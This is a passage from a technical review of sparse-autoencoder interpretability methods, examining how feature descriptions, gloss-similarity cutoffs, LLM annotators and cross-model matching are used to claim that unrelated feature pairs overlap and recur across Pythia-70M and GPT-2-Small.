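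Trained and random networks did differ in how widely a feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, and some features were active on many tokens but still had accurate glosses. Features in random networks mostly stayed limited to one or a few tokens. The gap in gloss scores was also wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, though Heap and colleagues still describe the results for its trained and random versions as similar.

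A plausible description with a high score is evidence that the feature follows some pattern in the text, but it does not prove that the model learned the pattern during training or uses it to predict the next token.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, the decoder directions started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions throughout training. The researchers tested descriptions of 200 features from Gemma-2-2B, each on 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts. The average accuracy was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

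Training could still adjust this SAE's random starting directions considerably, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with some perpendicular direction. When the researchers instead kept the encoder fixed at random values, the results were much worse, and only about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

The difference makes sense because the encoder determines when a feature is active, and that is what the written description covers. The test doesn't directly use the decoder direction. But Gong and colleagues calculate interference from decoder directions, so an accurate description is little evidence that the direction, or its angle to another direction, is meaningful.

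### What triggers a feature and what it does

A description based on activating texts covers the inputs that trigger a feature, but it may not match how the feature affects what the model writes. Huang and colleagues tested for this difference by swapping activations. For example, while a model reads "The year after 2023 is", the researchers set one or more of its neurons to the values they have when it reads "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001.

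The researchers chose neurons whose written descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, and tested each concept with a suitable task. On most tasks, swapping these neurons had about as much effect as swapping random ones, but neurons with descriptions about numbers had a larger effect. Neurons chosen by measuring activation on the relevant words had a much larger effect than those chosen by description, so the model contained neurons that mattered for the tasks, but the descriptions were not a reliable way to find them.

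*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose trigger and effect differ. The feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes war as a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A description based only on the activating texts would leave out the connection to war.

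Two proposed methods describe a feature's effect on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each possible next token. A language model then writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The other amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts, and it records which tokens' scores change most on average.

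Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the descriptions by steering the model along a feature and along two random ones, then asking a judge model which of the three sets of output fitted the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For one set of Gemma-2-2B features, the judge chose correctly 49.2 per cent of the time with ordinary glosses, compared with 56.5 and 54.9 per cent with the two output-based methods. Ordinary glosses were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, and combining the methods usually gave the best results on both tests. The study also included SAEs for GPT-2-Small and used GPT-4o-mini glosses from Neuronpedia, so the glosses in Gong and colleagues are probably also weaker at describing a feature's effect on output.

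Output-based descriptions could make some of the shared pairs look less strange. The matrix method starts from the decoder direction, so two features with a cosine of 0.4 should tend to promote some of the same tokens. Their descriptions might then overlap even if their activating texts do not. Gong and colleagues did not use output-based descriptions for their pairs.

An output-based description still assumes that a feature has a characteristic effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this assumption on three kinds of SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In many contexts where a feature was active, they removed it from the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how the scores of the possible next tokens changed. A consistent effect would change the scores in roughly the same direction each time. Few features showed this consistency, even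 among those with clear glosses.

Hoang and colleagues explain part of the variation with a distinction from programming. A *value-like* feature stands for fixed information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation on whatever the context supplies. In one task, the model reads a list of random words in which "enlarged" follows a certain sequence, and it should repeat "enlarged" when the sequence appears again. A feature that helps with copying will promote "enlarged" here and a different word in the next prompt, so no list of promoted tokens can describe it. An average over random prompts, as in the second method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, might not match the feature's effect in any one prompt.

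The effects of value-like features were more orderly, but they usually varied along several directions rather than one. The comparison is limited because the researchers studied one layer of one model and found at most 78 pointer-like features per task, but thousands of value-like ones. Still, it suggests that better-written descriptions can only partly solve the problem. A description of a copying feature would have to explain what the feature does with its context, which neither a topic nor a list of tokens does.

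### Several meanings in one sentence

Some features respond to texts that have little in common. A writer describing such a feature in one sentence can give only the most common meaning, list several, or use words vague enough to cover them all. For one feature from a trained Pythia-6.9B model, Heap and colleagues show a description so vague that it would fit almost any text. It mentions punctuation, prepositions and determiners, "often indicating connections, contrasts, or clarifications". The activating tokens shown with it include part of a programming kit's name, a square symbol and part of a Python function's name.

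Even a simple gloss can be hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 glosses contained the phrase "related to", and they ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language or something similarly exact.

One alternative is to group the examples before describing them. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) clusters the concepts that activate a neuron and determines the number of clusters automatically. A feature with three unrelated meanings could then have three descriptions instead of one sentence covering all three. However, Lee and colleagues developed the method for image networks, and its clusters still describe what activates a neuron, not what the neuron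 does.

Researchers can also measure whether a feature's examples belong together without writing a description of the feature. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes two tests. In intruder detection, a judge sees several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. The other test compares numerical representations of the texts. A badly written description can't distort the results of either test, but the tests don't produce a description that people can read.

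### A second writer

To test whether it matters which language model describes the features, Gong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write new glosses for one attention layer of Pythia-70M. They converted these and GPT-4o-mini's glosses into text embeddings and compared the similarities between features. Pairs of features with similar GPT-4o-mini glosses generally had similar DeepSeek-V3 glosses too. When they repeated the steering experiments with the new glosses, features with high interference again moved the output much more than a random baseline did, although the results were noisier because they came from a single layer.

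The check makes it unlikely that the findings for this layer depend on the habits of one writer. It does not address the other problems, because DeepSeek-V3 also received only top-activating texts and had to write a single sentence. If those texts are unrepresentative, two competent writers will produce the same incomplete description. Agreement about which features are similar also does not show that the descriptions are accurate. Gong and colleagues could have tested accuracy by using the descriptions to predict activations on new texts across the whole range of activation strengths.

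### Relations between features

A written description covers one feature at a time, and whoever writes it does not know which other features lie nearby, so they have no reason to mention what two neighbouring features have in common. All the methods discussed so far have this limitation, including the output-based ones.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one language model writes each feature's description from up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the activation range, and a different model tests it. The test includes random texts and texts in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar decoder direction is active. A description too vague to distinguish the two features will do badly on the second kind of text. But for a pair as different as New Guinea and file compression, both descriptions could easily pass without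 indicating why the directions are close.

An example in Gong and colleagues shows how a link between two features can be missing from their written descriptions. One feature has the gloss "References to playing cards and card-related concepts", and the other's gloss is about people who write economic studies. GPT-5-mini found that both respond to the word "card", which refers to a playing card in one case and is the surname Card in the other. The second gloss does not contain the name, but GPT-5-mini also had the activating texts.

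## How feature pairs are judged unrelated in meaning

The playing-card pair counted as unrelated because its two glosses have little in common, even though both features respond to the word "card". Gong, Lai and Song (2025) already compared features this way in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions*, an early version of the ICLR paper. They passed each gloss to an embedding model, a network that turns a text into a long vector. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors with similar directions. The *gloss similarity* of two features is the cosine between their glosses' vectors. Unlike interference, it does not depend on the features' directions inside the language model. A puzzling pair has high interference and low gloss similarity.

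### Where the cutoff lies

Gong and colleagues draw the line between related and unrelated at different points in different experiments:

| Experiment | Gloss similarity must be below |
|---|---|
| Steering along a neighbouring feature | four cutoffs, from 0.4 down to 0.15 |
| Adding tokens to the prompt | 0.3 |
| Asking whether shared pairs are related | 0.2 |
| Choosing the more related of two pairs | 0.4 |

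To support these values, they cite *OASIS* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) for a typical similarity of 0.05 to 0.30 between unrelated texts. Gao and colleagues were studying code search, and used the same OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, to compare short descriptions of computer functions with pieces of code. They fitted one bell curve to the scores of matching pairs and another to the scores of non-matching pairs, and set their threshold at 0.4, where the curves cross. A threshold for comparing descriptions with code may not suit comparisons between two one-sentence glosses. Many glosses also open with the same phrases, such as "references to" or "terms related to", which could raise their similarity regardless of what the features respond to.

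The early version of the study also used a cutoff of 0.5 to group features with similar glosses, for which Gong and colleagues cite Foote's *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024). But Foote used 0.5 as a distance between texts that activate the same neuron, and computed the vectors from the model's own activations and the neuron's input weights, so the number has no obvious meaning for glosses in a separate embedding model.

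Cosines from different embedding models generally aren't on the same scale. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared cosines from six embedding models with people's ratings of sentence pairs, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (equivalent). Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 in one model and 0.19 in another. The models differed most on pairs that people found unrelated, where two models' cosines for the same pair were 0.33 apart on average, compared with 0.08 for near-paraphrases. A cutoff for unrelatedness therefore falls in the range where raw values are hardest to interpret.

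The six models agreed much better on how to rank the pairs by similarity. Tacheny could bring their scores close together by fitting, for each model, an increasing function from its cosines to the human ratings. Text-embedding-3-large was not among the six, but the same method would work for glosses. If people rated a few hundred pairs of glosses, the researchers could say how similar two glosses with a score of 0.2 or 0.4 seem to a reader.

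### How many pairs pass

The order of the similarity scores is more reliable than their raw values, so it helps to know where each cutoff falls among all the pairs in a layer. In one layer of Pythia-70M, Gong and colleagues found that 29.6 per cent of feature pairs had a gloss similarity below 0.2 and 89.6 per cent were below 0.4. If all 32,768 features in that layer have glosses, each has on average about 9,700 "unrelated" partners at the lower cutoff and 29,400 at the higher one.

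The 0.4 cutoff therefore removes only the most similar tenth of pairs. This may be reasonable for random pairs, since most of them are probably unrelated. But pairs with close directions are not random. In the early version of the paper, the researchers noted that features with high interference mostly have similar meanings. When most pairs are related, a cutoff that works well on random pairs can let many related ones through.

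Suppose a layer has 1,000 closely overlapping pairs, of which 800 are related in meaning and 200 are not. If unrelated pairs fall below the 0.2 cutoff about as often as pairs in general, 60 of the 200 pass. If the glosses omit the relation in one related pair in twenty, 40 of the 800 also pass. The filter then removes 95 per cent of the related pairs, but 40 of the 100 pairs left are related. The real proportions are unknown, but the example shows that selecting for high interference and low gloss similarity also selects for pairs whose glosses omit what the features have in common.

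### Asking two language models

Gong and colleagues checked for such hidden relations by giving the shared pairs to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-mini. They selected the 459,229 pairs that had interference above 0.4, gloss similarity below 0.2, and a counterpart with similar glosses in the other model. For each pair, the annotator received both glosses and the five texts that most activate each feature, with the strongly activating tokens marked. It had to answer whether the features were related and, if so, briefly describe the relation.

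The prompt defined "related" generously. It included similar concepts, linguistic patterns, shared themes and complementary roles, and gave "boat" and "sand" as an example of a related pair because both belong to the beach. Four of the five worked examples in the prompt were related pairs. Even so, both annotators usually answered no:

| Pairs from | Related, DeepSeek-V3 | Related, GPT-5-mini | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
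|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 10.8% | 28.7% | 80.3% | 0.408 |
| GPT-2-Small | 3.7% | 18.4% | 83.8% | 0.221 |
| Both | 9.5% | 26.8% | 80.9% | not given |

For 27.7 per cent of the pairs, at least one annotator called the two features related. Judging from the percentages, about four fifths of the pairs came from Pythia-70M, so the combined figures mostly reflect that model.

Agreement of 80 per cent sounds high, but two annotators who nearly always answer no will agree most of the time whatever they read. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

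$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each annotator gave the same proportion of yes answers but assigned them at random. For Pythia-70M, p<sub>e</sub> is 0.108 × 0.287 + 0.892 × 0.713 = 0.667. The annotators' agreement was therefore about 41 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement for Pythia-70M, and 22 per cent for GPT-2-Small.

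The kappa values are low mostly because the annotators differed in how weak a link they would accept, rather than finding links in different pairs. The percentages imply that both annotators called 8.6 per cent of the pairs related (9.5 + 26.8 − 27.7), so about nine tenths of the pairs on DeepSeek-V3's list were also on GPT-5-mini's much longer one. Even if every pair on DeepSeek-V3's list had been on GPT-5-mini's, kappa would have reached only 0.46 for Pythia-70M and 0.29 for GPT-2-Small. The share of related pairs ranges from 9 to 28 per cent, depending on the standard used.

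### What the same prompt would find elsewhere

Gong and colleagues put only high-interference pairs to this prompt, so there is no chance baseline for the 27.7 per cent. A language model that has to look for any kind of association can find one between many unrelated things, and it can also overlook real ones. If r is the share of pairs that are really related, s is the share of those that the annotator recognizes, and f is the share of unrelated pairs for which it reports a link anyway, the share of yes answers is

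$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

GPT-5-mini reports a link for 26.8 per cent of the shared pairs (q = 0.268). Suppose it detects 60 per cent of real relations. Then about 40 per cent of the shared pairs are really related if it also reports a link for 5 per cent of unrelated pairs, but only about 5 per cent are if it does so for 25 per cent of unrelated pairs. The annotation results alone are consistent with both cases.

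One could estimate f by giving the annotators low-interference pairs with the same gloss similarity, since most of those pairs should be unrelated. To estimate s, one could give them pairs with a known relation that the glosses do not mention, such as features for two senses of the same word. Neither test would need human judges, though the lack of human judges is a separate problem.

If close to 27.7 per cent of low-interference pairs also had a recognizable relation, that would suggest that such relations can be found between any two features, and the shared pairs would look even less related than they do now. If the rate were 2 or 3 per cent, overlapping features would be about ten times as likely to have a recognizable relation as other features with equally dissimilar glosses. It would then be reasonable to suspect that the annotators had missed more relations of the same kinds among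 the remaining 72 per cent of the shared pairs.

On their conference slide, Gong and colleagues write that models mostly "fail to recognize the underlying association" in these pairs. This assumes an association exists, but two annotators who judge a pair unrelated could equally be right.

### Choosing the more related pair

A second test does include low-interference pairs. Gong and colleagues sampled 3,800 high-interference pairs and matched each with a pair from the same layer that had interference below 0.1 and nearly the same gloss similarity. GPT-5-mini received both pairs in random order, again with glosses and activating texts, and was asked to choose the pair whose features were more related. It chose the high-interference pair 64.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval: 62.8 to 65.8 per cent).

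To see what this means, suppose GPT-5-mini can tell that the high-interference pair is more related in a share p of the comparisons and guesses in the rest. It then chooses the high-interference pair in all of the first group and half of the second:

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = 0.643$$

This gives p = 0.286, so a visible difference in about 29 per cent of the comparisons would be enough to produce the result. The confidence interval gives a range of 26 to 32 per cent. The calculation assumes that the low-interference pair is never visibly more related. If it sometimes is, the two shares must differ by about 29 percentage points, for example with the high-interference pair visibly more related in 40 per cent of the comparisons and the low-interference pair in 11 per cent. The prompt allowed the answer "uncertain", and the reported percentage does not show how often GPT-5-mini gave it.

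The 29 per cent figure is close to the 27.7 per cent in the annotation study, but they measure different things. The paired test used the looser cutoff of 0.4. In the Pythia-70M layer described above, two thirds of the pairs below 0.4 are above 0.2, so they would not have qualified for the annotation study. The preference might come mainly from these more similar pairs. Matching was also looser in GPT-2-Small, where the gloss similarities could differ by 0.05, compared with 0.01 in Pythia-70M. Repeating the test on pairs below 0.2 would show whether the preference remains.

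Gong and colleagues call the effect modest and say the two studies together support their method of filtering out related pairs. The paired test is partly evidence against it. If gloss similarity captured every relation GPT-5-mini can recognize, two pairs with equal gloss similarity should look equally related, and the result should be about 50 per cent. Instead, the pairs with more interference looked more related.

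This also matters for the steering experiments in Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, where the effect on the target rose with interference even after the researchers controlled for gloss similarity. That control doesn't remove all relatedness in meaning, and the remaining relatedness tends to increase with interference. Part of the steering effect could therefore come from features that are related in ways their glosses do not mention. Repeating the experiments with only the pairs that both annotators called unrelated would be a stricter test.

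### Related in what way

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes *faceted* neurons from polysemantic ones. A faceted neuron responds to several things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, while a polysemantic neuron might respond to dice and poetry. The paper describes this distinction as subjective because nobody has defined what counts as a shared meaning. The same difficulty applies to pairs of features, since two features can belong to unrelated topics and still have something specific in common, such as a spelling or a grammatical role.

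Gong and colleagues print four pairs for which an annotator found a relation. Gloss similarity had missed all four, and each is of a different kind:

| Features | Reported relation | How one could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Playing cards; authors of economic studies | The word "card" and the surname Card | Compare the marked tokens |
| The string "acher"; researchers on the minimum wage | Both respond to parts of authors' names, such as "acher" and "Wascher" | Search the marked tokens for shared fragments |
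| "Dear" as a term of affection; the sacred | Both concern things of deep personal value | Ask several readers |
| Effects of imprisonment; statistics and predictions | Texts about prison often cite figures | Count how often both features are active in the same text |

The card relation is the most convincing, because anyone can check that the two words are spelled the same. The second relation is looser, because "Wascher" and "acher" both end in "cher" but "Wascher" does not contain "acher". Spelling relations are also the least surprising, since features for similar strings of letters might overlap without any hidden knowledge about economics.

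The link between prison and statistics is much weaker. Figures also appear in texts about health, football and the price of bread, so almost any topic could be linked to statistics in the same way. The link would be meaningful only if the statistics feature were active more often in texts about prison than in texts about other public questions. The link between "dear" and the sacred is similarly weak, since many words could be said to concern things people value. If GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3 accepted many links like these two, the 27.7 per cent includes many relations that do little to explain why the directions are close.

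A gloss can also easily omit grammatical relations between features. The features for surnames and place names in the steering example are both active on capitalized nouns. Two features could also both be active at the same position in a sentence or in the same type of document, such as legal contracts or code comments. The annotation prompt included linguistic patterns, but the question was whether the features were "semantically related", and an annotator could reasonably decide that two features active after an opening bracket are not.

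The annotators found no relation for the other four printed pairs. One pairs New Guinea with file compression. Another pairs Beethoven with frustration, for which Gong and colleagues added a possible explanation of their own. A third pairs the abbreviation "ob" with a ride-sharing company. The last pairs turbidity, or cloudiness in a liquid, with particular music artists. These two features might share a word fragment, since the name of the band Disturbed contains "turb". This is only a guess, because the gloss does not name any artists and the annotators saw no such link in the activating texts. A program could check it, along with every other pair, by comparing the marked tokens letter by letter.

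Five texts per feature may not be enough for such a check. In one GPT-2-Small neuron, Foote found almost 50 times as many examples of the main behaviour as of a second, unrelated one. If the texts that most strongly activate a feature had the same mixture, a sample of five would include the rare behaviour only about 9 per cent of the time. When the sample missed it, annotators would judge a pair unrelated even if the two features overlapped because of that behaviour. Neuronpedia stores roughly 50 texts for each active feature, so a larger sample is available. One could group each feature's texts by what activates the feature, as Foote did for neurons, and then compare the two features' groups.

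### Words with the same spelling

The playing-card pair might be rare, or it might be one of thousands. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) give a reason to expect more pairs like it. They asked whether words with several meanings cause some of the overlap that researchers attribute to superposition. For example, a neuron that responds to both financial banks and river banks looks polysemantic, but it may just respond to the word "bank".

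They took 407 English nouns and verbs from a corpus in which people had marked the sense of each word, and compared the neuron activations for pairs of sentences under four conditions:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

Activations were most similar for the same word with the same meaning and least similar for unrelated words. Between these extremes, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activations than different words with the same meaning in all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosines were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

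Ait Hou and Hwa express the size of the effect as a ratio, where M is the average similarity in each condition:

$$R_{\mathrm{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

A positive value means that a shared word matters more than a shared meaning. In GPT-2-Small, the ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, as later layers incorporated more context. Much of the effect in the first layer comes from the input, because each token enters the model as the same vector wherever it occurs. The ratio computed from those vectors alone was 0.71.

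These similarities are between activations rather than SAE decoder directions, so they do not measure interference. But they suggest how a pair like the two "card" features could arise. Every occurrence of "card" adds a similar component to the activations, whether it refers to a game or a person. If an SAE learns separate features for the two uses, both decoder directions can contain that component. If the component is large enough, the cosine between them would be above 0.4. The same pair could appear in any model trained on enough English, since the spelling would be the same in each model's training data.

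An SAE may also fail to separate the senses at all. Ait Hou and Hwa called a feature *sense-blind* if it was active for both senses of a word and its average activation hardly differed between them. Of the SAE features active on their words, 18 to 32 per cent were sense-blind in GPT-2-Small, depending on the layer and dictionary, and 19 to 36 per cent in Pythia-410M. A dictionary four times as large gave similar results. If the gloss for a sense-blind feature mentions only one sense, the feature's overlap with a feature for the other sense will look mysterious.

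*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) also tested SAEs on words with several meanings. It found that SAEs designed to better balance accurate reconstruction and sparsity did not necessarily extract features with a single meaning. Both studies suggest that improving SAEs on the usual measures would not by itself remove the confusion between words and meanings.

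The figure of 18 to 36 per cent probably overestimates how many features respond to spelling, because a feature can be sense-blind without depending on either meaning or spelling. For example, a feature that is active on every noun would respond equally to both kinds of bank. The example that Ait Hou and Hwa discuss at most length seems to be of this sort. It is a GPT-2-Small feature glossed as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win", and was active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form, though it is hard to see which form. The example does show how badly a gloss can describe a feature.

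The classification of individual features is also rough. A feature met the criterion if its average activations for the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. With about ten sentences per sense, chance alone shifts this difference by nearly that much.

For neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa used a stricter method. They ignored the sense labels and looked for neurons that responded reliably to one word and much less to others. Two thirds of these were sense-blind. When they adjusted a standard polysemanticity score for such neurons in GPT-2-Small, 6.5 per cent of the high-scoring neurons in one middle layer no longer counted as polysemantic. The average across layers was 10.4 per cent. They call this a conservative lower bound. If shared pairs behaved similarly, word forms would explain a noticeable minority of them.

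### Testing the shared pairs for word forms

Ait Hou and Hwa recommend checking whether a feature's strongest examples share a word. To extend this check to pairs, a program could record whether the two features' marked tokens share a word or a fragment of, say, four letters, for each of the 459,229 pairs. Common fragments such as "tion" turn up in many features, so the same count for low-interference pairs with equal gloss similarity would serve as the chance baseline. This method would take much less computation than asking a language model and would give the same answer every time.

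Matching letters would still not prove that spelling causes the overlap. To test this, one can remove the part of activation space that represents word identity and measure the interference again. Ait Hou and Hwa located this part in GPT-2-Small and Pythia-1B by subtracting the average activations for a word's synonyms from those for the word itself, which leaves mostly what is specific to the word. They did this for 62 words and found the main directions along which the differences varied. Removing 20 of these directions, at most 1 per cent of the dimensions, reduced the gap between the same-word and same-meaning conditions by 37 to 51 per cent, and removing 50 reversed the gap.

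For the shared pairs, the procedure would subtract these directions from both decoder directions before computing the cosine. The cosine for a pair like "card" and Card should then drop below 0.4, while the cosine for a pair related in some other way should stay above it. Researchers would have to find the directions separately for each layer and component that has an SAE, and 62 words may be too few to cover the names and fragments in the pairs. Twenty directions are also a larger share of the 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M than of the 3,072 neurons per layer that Ait Hou and Hwa analysed in GPT-2-Small. Removing any 20 directions along which the activations vary strongly might lower many cosines, so the comparison should include removing 20 such directions that are unrelated to word identity.

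## How the same feature pair is identified in two models

Researchers can't take the New Guinea direction from Pythia-70M and look for it in GPT-2-Small, because the two models have no axes in common. The same is true of two models of equal size, since each starts training from its own random weights. Researchers first need some other reason to treat features in two models as the same.

### Matching single features

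The easiest method is to compare the features' written descriptions. This works for any two models that have them, but it can match different features whose descriptions are similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that one SAE for Pythia-160M had a feature for an "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and another for abbreviated geographical or institutional references, usually in legal citations. These are separate features in the same SAE, but based on their descriptions, either could be matched to the same feature in another model.

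A stricter method runs both models on the same texts and correlates their features' activations token by token. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) matched each feature with the one in the other model that had the highest correlation. This method fails mainly on rare features. For the Pythia models, Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens, so a feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times, and a single coincidence could determine its match. The method also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together. Lan and colleagues compared only models that divide text into the same tokens, whereas Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small divide it differently.

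If two activation spaces have the same number of dimensions, one can try to rotate one onto the other. Let each row of **A**₁ and **A**₂ be the activation vector of one token in the first and second model. The best rotation is then

$$R = \underset{O}{\arg\min}\ \lVert \mathbf{A}_2 O - \mathbf{A}_1 \rVert_F$$

where O can be any matrix that preserves lengths and angles, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences. Two features match if their directions coincide after the rotation. The error to watch for is that the fit depends mostly on the directions along which activations vary most, so a rotation can suit the activations as a whole and still misplace a rare feature. For Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, no rotation exists at all, because their activation vectors have 512 and 768 coordinates. One would need a more general linear map, which can change the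 angles between features.

Researchers can also avoid matching features by training one dictionary on both models, with a separate encoder and decoder for each. Feature 500, for example, is then the same feature in both models by definition. However, training may force two different properties into one entry.

### How glosses enter the definition twice

Gong and colleagues used the first of these methods. They counted a pair in their annotation study as shared only if its "cross-model feature-pair semantic similarity" was above 0.5. They do not specify whether this threshold applies to each feature separately or to the pair as a whole. If it applies to an average, a close match on one feature could make up for a poor match on the other.

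Glosses therefore determine both whether a pair is unrelated and whether it recurs, so one faulty gloss can affect both decisions. For example, the second gloss in the playing-card pair leaves out the surname Card. If the other model has a similar feature, GPT-4o-mini would probably leave the surname out of that gloss too. The pair would then count as shared because it was correctly matched across the models but wrongly judged unrelated in both.

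Vague glosses cause a different problem. A gloss such as "patterns of punctuation and formatting" differs from the gloss of almost any topic-specific feature, so the feature easily counts as unrelated to its neighbours. The gloss also resembles those of many formatting features in the other model, so the feature is easy to match with one of them.

Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by meaning alone. This gave good results in some cases but not consistently, and they suggest that the pairings may have been worse than those based on activity.

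The number of pairs from each model also suggests that *Signal in the Noise* matched pairs loosely. About 370,000 of the 459,229 annotated pairs seem to come from Pythia-70M and about 90,000 from GPT-2-Small. If every pair had one counterpart, the two numbers would be equal. Unless the researchers sampled the two models differently, an average of about four pairs in Pythia-70M share each counterpart in GPT-2-Small.

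Loose matching can easily succeed by chance, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each feature's gloss has a similarity above 0.5 with 1 per cent of the glosses in a GPT-2-Small dictionary, or 328 features. Each pair then has 328 × 328, or about 107,000, candidate counterparts. If only one candidate in 10,000 has a cosine above 0.4, about 11 will pass that threshold even if the two models have nothing in common, and almost every pair in Pythia-70M would count as shared. If each gloss matches only 0.1 per cent of the GPT-2-Small glosses, the expected number falls to 0.11, and about one pair in ten would have a match by chance. These figures are for a single dictionary, and GPT-2-Small has several in each layer.

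### Two missing numbers

The count of 459,229 would be meaningful if we also knew the true rate of chance matches and the share of close pairs in one model that are also close in the other. Gong and colleagues report neither number, although one could calculate both from the public SAEs and glosses.

A *shuffle test* would give the first number, but reassigning all the glosses in GPT-2-Small at random and recounting the matches would overstate how many occur by chance. Features with close directions usually have similar glosses, so few close pairs count as unrelated. After a random reassignment, the glosses of close pairs would be no more similar than those of any other pairs, and in the Pythia-70M layer discussed earlier, almost 30 per cent of all pairs have a gloss similarity below 0.2. The shuffled model would therefore contain far more unrelated close pairs than the real one, and more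 opportunities for a match.

A fairer test would shuffle only the partners:

1. List the close, unrelated pairs in each model.
2. In the GPT-2-Small list, exchange partners between pairs at random. Each feature keeps its gloss and its number of partners, and no exchange may bring together two features with similar glosses.
3. Count how many pairs in Pythia-70M still have a match.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and compare the results with the real count.

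Shuffling the pairings doesn't change a feature's gloss or its number of partners, so matches caused by vague glosses would appear in the shuffled counts too. Only matches beyond those counts would be evidence that particular pairs recur.

The same test can show how specific the sharing is. Suppose both models place surnames near place names. A Pythia-70M pair for "Wilson" and "Dublin" might then match a GPT-2-Small pair for "Murphy" and "Boston" because the glosses of both pairs mention surnames and cities. One could check for this by swapping partners only within a topic, so that each surname feature is paired with a different city. If the number of matches drops, the models share particular pairs, but if it stays the same, they share only the link between the two topics.

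To find the second number, one would start with pairs whose features both have a counterpart in the other model, whether or not the counterparts are close to each other. The result might look like this:

| Unrelated pairs in Pythia-70M | Number | Counterparts close in GPT-2-Small | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine above 0.4 | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |
| Cosine below 0.1 | 10,000 | 30 | 0.3% |

In this invented example, a feature pair that is close in one model is ten times as likely to be close in the other, so there is a real correspondence between the models. But 97 per cent of the close pairs are not close in the other model, so calling the organization stable across models would be misleading.

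The 370,000 shared pairs could be a large or small fraction of the pairs in Pythia-70M that are both close and unrelated. With three SAEs in each of its six layers, the model has about 9.7 billion possible pairs. If one in 10,000 of these is both close and unrelated, the shared pairs make up about 38 per cent of that group, but if one in 1,000 is, they make up about 4 per cent.

### Shared features, close pairs and distances

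Two models can share features without sharing close pairs. Suppose both have features for dogs, cats and taxes. In one model, the dog and cat features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the tax feature is perpendicular to both. In the other, the dog and tax features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the cat feature is perpendicular to both.

Two models can also share an overall pattern of distances, so that features relatively close in one tend to be relatively close in the other. This pattern covers all pairs, most of which are nearly perpendicular. It could therefore match even if most pairs above 0.4 did not recur, and a few thousand recurring close pairs among hundreds of millions would hardly affect a measure of it.

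The conclusion of *Signal in the Noise* depends on close pairs, while most other research is about single features. Evidence that features recur helps only in part, because a match between features is usually approximate. Researchers often count two directions as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7. Suppose A and B have a cosine of 0.4 with each other, and a second SAE for the same model finds versions of them that each have a cosine of 0.7 with the original. If the remaining parts of the new directions are unrelated to each other, the expected cosine between them is

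$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \approx 0.2$$

so both features recur but the pair is no longer close. Even with matches of 0.95, the cosine would fall to 0.36, just below the threshold. Pairs with much higher interference have more room to survive such changes.

### Several SAEs for one model

A useful baseline for comparing two models is how much SAEs trained on the same model differ. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

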